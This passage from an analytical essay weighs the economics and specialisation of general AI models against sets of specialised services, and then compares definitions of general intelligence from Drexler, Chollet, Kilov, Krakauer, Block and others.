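Barnett's figures give 999 / (1,000 − 1) = 1, so the general model pays for itself from the second task onwards. This is about the strongest case for a general model, because he assumes that a separate system for a single task costs as much as the general model. If a general model costs $1 billion, a separate system $5 million and an adaptation $1 million, the break-even point is 250 tasks. If separate systems cost only $1.5 million, it is 2,000 tasks. If a task is so simple that a separate system costs no more than an adaptation, the general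 model never pays for itself on such tasks.

The cost of a separate system also depends on how good it has to be. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models adapted from a multilingual one. The adapted models were better at first, but the ones trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the cost of the multilingual model, which is fair if somebody else has already paid for it.

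Larger models need more data before training from scratch becomes worthwhile. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach that point grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.65, so the number of tokens grows with the power 0.65. A model of 7 billion parameters would need between 325 and 640 billion tokens, whereas the organisations that FlexOlmo simulated had 50 billion each. Few fields have enough text to make training from scratch worthwhile, though English as a whole does.

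None of this includes the cost of running the model. Barnett expects developers to compress a general model after adapting it, because a model with such broad knowledge is expensive to use for one job. As with the service that describes photographs, compression is worthwhile only if enough people use the smaller model. If making it costs $200,000 and saves one cent per request, the savings cover the cost after 20 million requests. A popular translation service would reach that number quickly, but a service that advises on eighteenth-century dyes might never reach it, so its owner should keep using the general model.

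Barnett also thinks the right degree of specialisation depends on the job. Running a company may benefit from as much general ability as possible, while acceptable translation needs far less computation.

### How lumpy AI services are

In a related question about Drexler's model, the economist Robin Hanson asked how lumpy AI services are. Progress is lumpy if most of its value comes from a few large innovations rather than thousands of small ones. Hanson expected it to be fairly smooth, whereas Barnett's hypothetical general model would be a single enormous innovation.

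Even with Barnett's figures, the general model's share of total spending falls as the number of services grows. The model accounts for 99.9% of the cost of automating the first task. By the time developers have adapted it to 999 tasks, they have spent as much on the adaptations as on the model. An economy with a hundred thousand AI services would have spent about a hundred times as much on adaptations as on the model.

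General ability may arrive in stages. Barnett points out that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that it would take five to ten more orders of magnitude of training computation to go from a model barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate almost everything. Developers would build many intermediate models along the way, and each would make some new services worthwhile.

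Barnett expects only a few companies to be able to afford the best foundation models, so most AI services would be modified versions of a handful of them. Problems in a foundation model could carry over to all the services built on it, which would then be little use for checking one another.

Drexler's report argued that anyone who proposes a single general system has to explain how so many different functions could fit inside it. In 2023, he conceded that language models had weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively, by showing that one system can do a great many things. He still expected the best systems for general use to consist of several models, even for tasks that involve only language. He thought the most versatile services would work out what people want and coordinate other models to provide it.

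The medical results fit this mixed picture fairly well. The broad knowledge comes from general training, and developers then add tuning, search and procedures for a particular group of users. Calling the product a general model with extras or a specialised service is partly a matter of taste, but the product is not the set of separately trained specialists that Drexler described in 2019.

### The case for specialists

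Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think developers have drawn the wrong lesson from general models. They argue that a system with limited resources has to divide them among all its tasks, so a specialist with the same resources should perform better at its own task. They compare this to evolution, in which a species that can live in many environments is seldom the best adapted to any of them.

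They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem as mathematical support. It states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, because a method can do well on some problems only by making assumptions that cause it to do badly on others. This is true, but nearly all the problems in that average are patternless, like predicting a list of random numbers. The problems people care about have a lot in common, since they concern the same physical world and people describe them in the same languages. A method that does badly on problems nobody has can therefore be good at chemistry, law and translation together.

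Their argument about dividing resources is better, but it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Sometimes it does, through transfer, and they accept that this happens when tasks share an underlying structure. Longpre and colleagues found that four times as many languages need only 1.4 times as many parameters. One has to measure how much the argument applies to a given pair of fields, and it may well be right for proteins and laundry.

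Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system could match specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", as a mixture of experts does. This makes their case for specialisation hard to test, because a general model's loss to AlphaFold would count in its favour, and a win could be credited to specialised parts inside the model. In the mixtures of experts that researchers have examined, chemistry knowledge is spread over many experts that also do other work, so the specialisation inside such a model is not much like a set of specialists.

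The paper's proposal has more in common with foundation models than its title suggests. It recommends judging a system by how quickly it can learn a new task, and having the system first acquire generic knowledge by learning to predict parts of unlabelled data. Such a system would be broad before it became specialised. The proposal differs from the approach of companies building general models by calling for a variety of designs and questioning whether predicting the next word is a good enough way to learn about the physical world.

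Belova and colleagues make a more practical case for groups of specialised models. They argue that AI's main use of energy has shifted from training models to running them, and that models that reason at length have greatly increased the energy each request needs. A specialist with between 3 and 32 billion parameters could run on local hardware, in some cases on a phone. Its owner could replace it when the law or the medical evidence changed, without retraining anything else. It could also learn from good sources that general models never see, such as a company's internal engineering reports.

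They think a small model trained only on the text of one field would learn its vocabulary and facts but not how to reason with them. They propose writing down the field's structure explicitly, for example as a graph in which "aluminium" and "iron" are linked by "corrodes before", and generating training problems from it. A program can follow two or three links to produce a question whose answer is certain to agree with the graph. They cite AlphaGeometry as one example of what explicit structure can do. It uses a learned model to guide a program that makes strict geometrical deductions, and it solves problems at the level of the mathematical Olympiad.

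Geometry has had exact rules since Euclid, but nobody has written down the structure of customer relations, and a graph may not be able to capture it. Building a graph for every field would add substantially to *s*, the cost of each separate system. The method looks most promising in fields where experts have already done much of this work, such as parts of medicine, chemistry and law.

Specialised models also save less energy than their total size suggests, because many general models now use only some of their parameters at a time. Tencent's translator does the same, so it needs less computation per word than a specialist that uses all of its 7 billion parameters at once. But it has to keep all 30 billion of its parameters in memory, which rules out most phones. The stronger argument for small specialists is that general models did much better than Tencent's translator only when they reasoned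 first, which means paying for many extra words with every request. A customer who needs millions of adequate translations a day may prefer the specialist even though the general model is better.

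## Whether covering every task amounts to general intelligence

Suppose a set of AI services could do every task people brought to it, at a price they were willing to pay. Whether the set would be generally intelligent is partly a question of definition. But the competing definitions also differ on what matters when someone brings the set a task nobody has seen before.

### Sets and networks as general intelligence

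In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler concludes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of AI services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He takes general intelligence to be a capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and abilities, including engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning. His model calls for a capacity to develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of services that provide the same knowledge and abilities. It differs from the usual picture mainly in not assuming that a well-integrated intelligence has to be a single agent.

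The argument replaces "learn" with "develop", which is reasonable only if the set of services develops new ones itself. If a hospital without a heart specialist hires one, it can treat heart patients the next day, but few people would say the hospital had learned cardiology. It would be more reasonable to say so if its own staff had trained a junior doctor in the specialty. Drexler's set is like the hospital that trains its own doctors, because some of its services build others.

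Google DeepMind researcher Tomašev, with Franklin and colleagues (2025), describes something similar that nobody designs as a whole. Their paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, uses the name "patchwork AGI" for general capability that first appears in a network of agents, each of which falls short of it alone. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. An agent that receives a task it does badly passes it to one with more skill or better tools. If no agent can do the whole task, several divide it up or work on it jointly.

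Their example is a financial report. Agent A delegates the search for market news and company filings to agent B. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the four can produce an analysis that none could produce alone.

Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator did much better than single agents at financial analysis, but single agents still succeeded about a third of the time. The teams improved on something one agent could partly do, which is a weaker result than the new ability in this example.

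For a network to become generally capable in this way, its agents must be able to communicate, and shared protocols for exchanging requests already exist. The agents also need a way to find one another, such as a directory of agents and tools. A central coordinator would help but may not be essential, since agents could buy skills from one another directly. Transaction costs also have to be low. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse if connecting agents and putting them to work stays expensive.

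The effect of these costs depends on the alternative. Suppose four specialised agents charge $0.10 each for their parts of a report, a general agent charges $1 for the whole report, and every hand-off costs *t* dollars. The specialists are cheaper if

0.40 + 4*t* < 1.00

which means that *t* has to be below $0.15. But if no single agent can write the report and the customer would pay $5 for it, the team is worth using until *t* reaches $1.15. In this example, moderately expensive hand-offs would stop agents from delegating work that one agent could do anyway, and would leave the collaborations that give the network new abilities.

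Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. This test would miss a set of services in which at least one service could do each task unaided. The set would satisfy their definition of AGI, but there would be no collaboration to observe.

They also allow the network to include people. They would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, do the coordinating, and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs. They admit that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a large company with good software can already do most of what people routinely do.

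### An archipelago of experts

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) thinks the specialists need hardly be connected to count as intelligent together. He imagines an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of separate modules with no principles in common. One diagnoses diseases of the retina, another plans deliveries and another reads legal documents. He thinks human intelligence consists mostly of brittle skills that work only in their own fields, so anyone who calls people intelligent should call the archipelago intelligent too.

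Part of his evidence is a set of experiments that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980. Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress whose roads had mines that a large force would set off. The general split his army into small groups that converged on the fortress from all sides. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution when they weren't told that the story was relevant. In another, everyone found it after being told to use the story as a hint.

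Experts also have trouble outside their usual work. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Expert accountants had more difficulty than novices applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0, but a month later only drew 3–3 with him when both had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov infers that Kasparov's advantage had come mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly.

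Kilov accepts that some ideas really do transfer between fields, but suggests that scientists who seem to discover one after another may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten of them will get at least 15 heads. The true figure is higher. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of tosses, 21,700 have 15 or more heads, so the expected number of people is

10,000 × 21,700 / 2²⁰ ≈ 207

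The correction helps his argument, because luck can be mistaken for talent more often than he claimed. But coin flips can't show how much of a scientist's success is luck.

A bigger difficulty is that most of this evidence concerns skills people already have and shows little about how they learned them. One study Kilov cites found that surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator, but earlier experience with that simulator did. Surgeons could apparently learn to use it, as they had learned to read, drive and perform surgery. A fixed archipelago couldn't do the same, because somebody would have to build the new module, and Kilov doesn't include a builder among the experts. His argument therefore has more force against the view that intelligence requires easy transfer between tasks than against the view that it requires the ability to learn.

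### Doing more with less

Kilov was replying to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which distinguishes intelligence from capability. A calculator is capable because engineers have given it efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between two of those methods or adapt one to a new purpose. The paper argues that a gifted mathematician is much more than a large collection of calculators. It describes intelligence as doing "more with less", which means explaining a growing number of things with a few basic ideas instead of needing a new rule for every new problem ("more with more").

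Their main example is the inverse square law. The gravitational force between two planets, the electric force between two charges and the intensity of sound from a small source in the open are all proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance. Someone who knows that doubling the distance between two planets cuts the force to a quarter can apply the same rule to the intensity of sound.

Suppose a set has one service for gravity and another for electric forces. Both give correct answers, but nothing in the set represents what the two forces have in common. When a customer asks about sound, the set has to train an acoustics service from examples, although two of its services already use the right formula. A development service that compared the existing services might notice the formula and reuse it, and the set would then be doing what Krakauer and colleagues ask. Drexler expects developers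 to start from services near the new task, but a task space organised partly by subject could easily put acoustics far from gravity.

This standard doesn't favour a general system over a set of services, because a single network can also do more with more. Krakauer and colleagues criticise large language models, which they think have at best shown capability. In an experiment that illustrates their point, three such models failed to apply Newton's law to a list of numbers, though they could have stated it.

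Krakauer and colleagues add that people can pass on a compact idea in a few words. They cite research in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairs of symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed patterns of brain activity that let them infer which set was in use. People could also develop these patterns within minutes after someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown this in a language model. But language models can take on new tasks from written instructions, so the claimed difference is in what happens inside them, which is harder to check than what they can do.

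Kilov objects that this standard would exclude most human thinking. The 12 people who missed the connection between the fortress and the tumour are evidence for his objection. But people readily used the connection once they had a hint, which fits what Krakauer and colleagues say about instruction.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, using a general ability that could have served for many other things. A chess program may play well only because researchers designed it to, in which case its play demonstrates their intelligence, not its own. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of acquiring a broad range of skills.

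A longer list of tasks still doesn't test for general intelligence, because developers who know the list can prepare a system for every task on it. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Most of the positions handled by a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility are new to it, but the program doesn't generalise, because its developer accounted for all of them in advance.

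Suppose one set of 1,000 services needs 10,000 examples to build another service, while a second set of ten services needs only 20. Customers whose tasks are among the thousand will prefer the larger set. If a customer brings a new task with 500 examples, only the smaller set can learn it. The smaller set is therefore more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though it covers fewer tasks.

The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the abstract puzzles Chollet's approach uses as a test, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. This is a problem with the test more than with the definition, because one could also measure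 efficient learning by counting the examples a set of services needs to learn a new commercial task.

A definition based on human abilities gives learning a smaller part. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities worth 10% each, including general knowledge, reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored 57% in total, with 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for storing memories.

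Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined expertise of all educated people from their standard for general intelligence. A set of fixed services could have all that expertise and still score no more than 90%, because it would store nothing new, while an adult who knew no organic chemistry might score 100%. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve the term "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of people. A set of services could therefore rival an organisation in many fields and still lack the ability to store new information, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect of an individual.

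These positions require different combinations of coverage, pooling and learning new tasks:

| Position | Coverage | Pooling | Learning new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | An indefinitely broad range | Required in part, since the services must be integrated | Required |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Whatever people routinely do | Required when no agent can do a task alone | Not required, since new agents can add skills |
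| Kilov | A very large number of fields | Not required | Not required |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Not enough, however broad | Required, through ideas that apply across fields | Required, with little effort |
| Chollet | Not enough, however broad | Useful only if it speeds up learning | Required, and efficiently |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | Required as far as an educated adult can do it | Required as far as an educated adult can do it |

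A fixed set of isolated services could meet Kilov's standard for general intelligence. It could also meet the definition of AGI that Tomašev and colleagues use, but only if it had a service for every task people routinely perform.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that correct answers alone could ever be enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a team of programmers who write out every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After the person replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far and repeats the process.

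The machine would talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, with 100 sentences in an hour's conversation:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

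Block also describes a version that stores one reply to each thing the person might say. If the two sides take turns, only the person's 50 sentences can vary, which leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ possible conversations. Even this is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

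No real set of services, however, could store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so one that could discuss anything would have to work out most of its replies from much less stored information. Very broad coverage with limited memory is therefore some evidence of the compression that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But no test comes close to checking 10⁷⁵⁰ cases. Lu and colleagues compared routers on 8,400 questions, and a table with 8,400 rows could answer all of them correctly but no others.

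A defender of Drexler can reply that a set of services that can extend itself is not a lookup table. Block would partly agree. He says that a machine built with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not the parents. But he also imagines programmers who keep adding to a machine's list of conversations so that it never runs out, and he doesn't think this would make the machine intelligent.

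Growth is therefore not enough; it also matters where the new answers come from. If engineers add a service whenever customers complain about a gap, the set grows in much the same way as Block's list. The set itself does the learning when one of its own services builds the new one from a customer's examples.

Another of Block's examples fits routers well. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, though he contributes nothing to them. A router that forwards a chemistry question and returns the answer deserves no more credit for the chemistry than Jones does for the chess. But the chemistry service belongs to the set, whereas the grandmasters were Jones's opponents. The example shows that the router's answers can be poor evidence of the router's own knowledge, but not that the set as a whole lacks knowledge.

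Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows it to be unintelligent. If this is right, sufficiently good tests could distinguish a set of services from a lookup table without anyone examining their internal processes. The obvious tests would use tasks that the developers had not foreseen, which Chollet recommends for separate reasons.

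### A general system hidden in the set

Adding a service that can learn or build anything answers Block's objection but raises another. If the set is complete only because it includes that service, or a planner that understands every field, that one member may be the general system and the other services its tools.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, discussed Drexler's report with Rohin Shah. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to all the other services over the internet. Shah had himself described such a pair, in which the first service thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and the second carries out the next step. Each has a bounded job, but Shah said the combination is generally intelligent.

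Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call this pair an AGI agent, because nobody has trained it as a whole to pursue a single long-term goal. That may matter for safety, but Shah didn't dispute what the pair can do. Drexler already accepts that services can be generally intelligent together. It is harder to tell whether the plan maker is general on its own.

Dai also asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss whatever was new about the technology. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and the world would then no longer fit Drexler's model.

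Shah admitted he couldn't say how to build such a service. He pictured splitting a question into smaller ones, with a separate service answering each. This helps only if something can choose the right smaller questions, which is probably most of the difficulty for a new technology.

In correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that a general system seems simpler than a set of services only because its workings are hidden. Some mechanism must combine the system's abilities, and developers could presumably use the same mechanism to combine services. For example, services could exchange vectors, and developers could jointly fine-tune services that often work on the same tasks. Shah doubted Drexler's view that specialised fields have little to do with one another. He suspected that they seem separate only because human minds are limited, but said he didn't know how to argue for this.

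Drexler's point about mechanisms is a good answer to the claim that only a single system can integrate its knowledge, but it also makes separate services less distinct from a single system. Services that exchange vectors and train together may end up much like the experts inside one network, whose knowledge of chemistry nobody can separate from the rest. Shah expected sets of services to handle the most complex tasks first, with integrated systems replacing them one task at a time as data, computing power and model size increased.

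Drexler expects the service that builds other services to delegate to narrower ones, so it may be less of a general system than it appears. Some part of the process must still handle unfamiliar tasks, but that part can be general without containing much knowledge. For example, the basic rule for training a neural network is the same for chess, proteins and translation, and contains no information about any of them.

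The knowledge then has to come from the examples and from the way of measuring errors. For translation, people have already supplied both. For forestry, someone has to decide what would count as a good forest in fifty years, and which early signs predict it. The builder doesn't need to know anything about trees if the customer can specify this, but a builder that has to work it out for every field becomes the general-purpose reasoner that Dai described.

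Whether a planner counts as a general system depends on how much knowledge of each field one requires it to have. For familiar work, Drexler's plant manager can rely on a list of standard questions. For unfamiliar work, a planner has to recognise which fields matter, so it needs at least slight knowledge of nearly every field. It might know that old dyes were invented at particular dates and that traces of some chemicals crack steel, yet be unable to identify a dye or choose a pipe. Such a planner would have very broad but shallow knowledge, and the set of services would still depend on its specialists.

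The agents in today's networks are often more general than this. Tomašev and colleagues point out that they may all be copies of one base model. If that model is a large language model, even an agent that only searches for company filings has broad knowledge.
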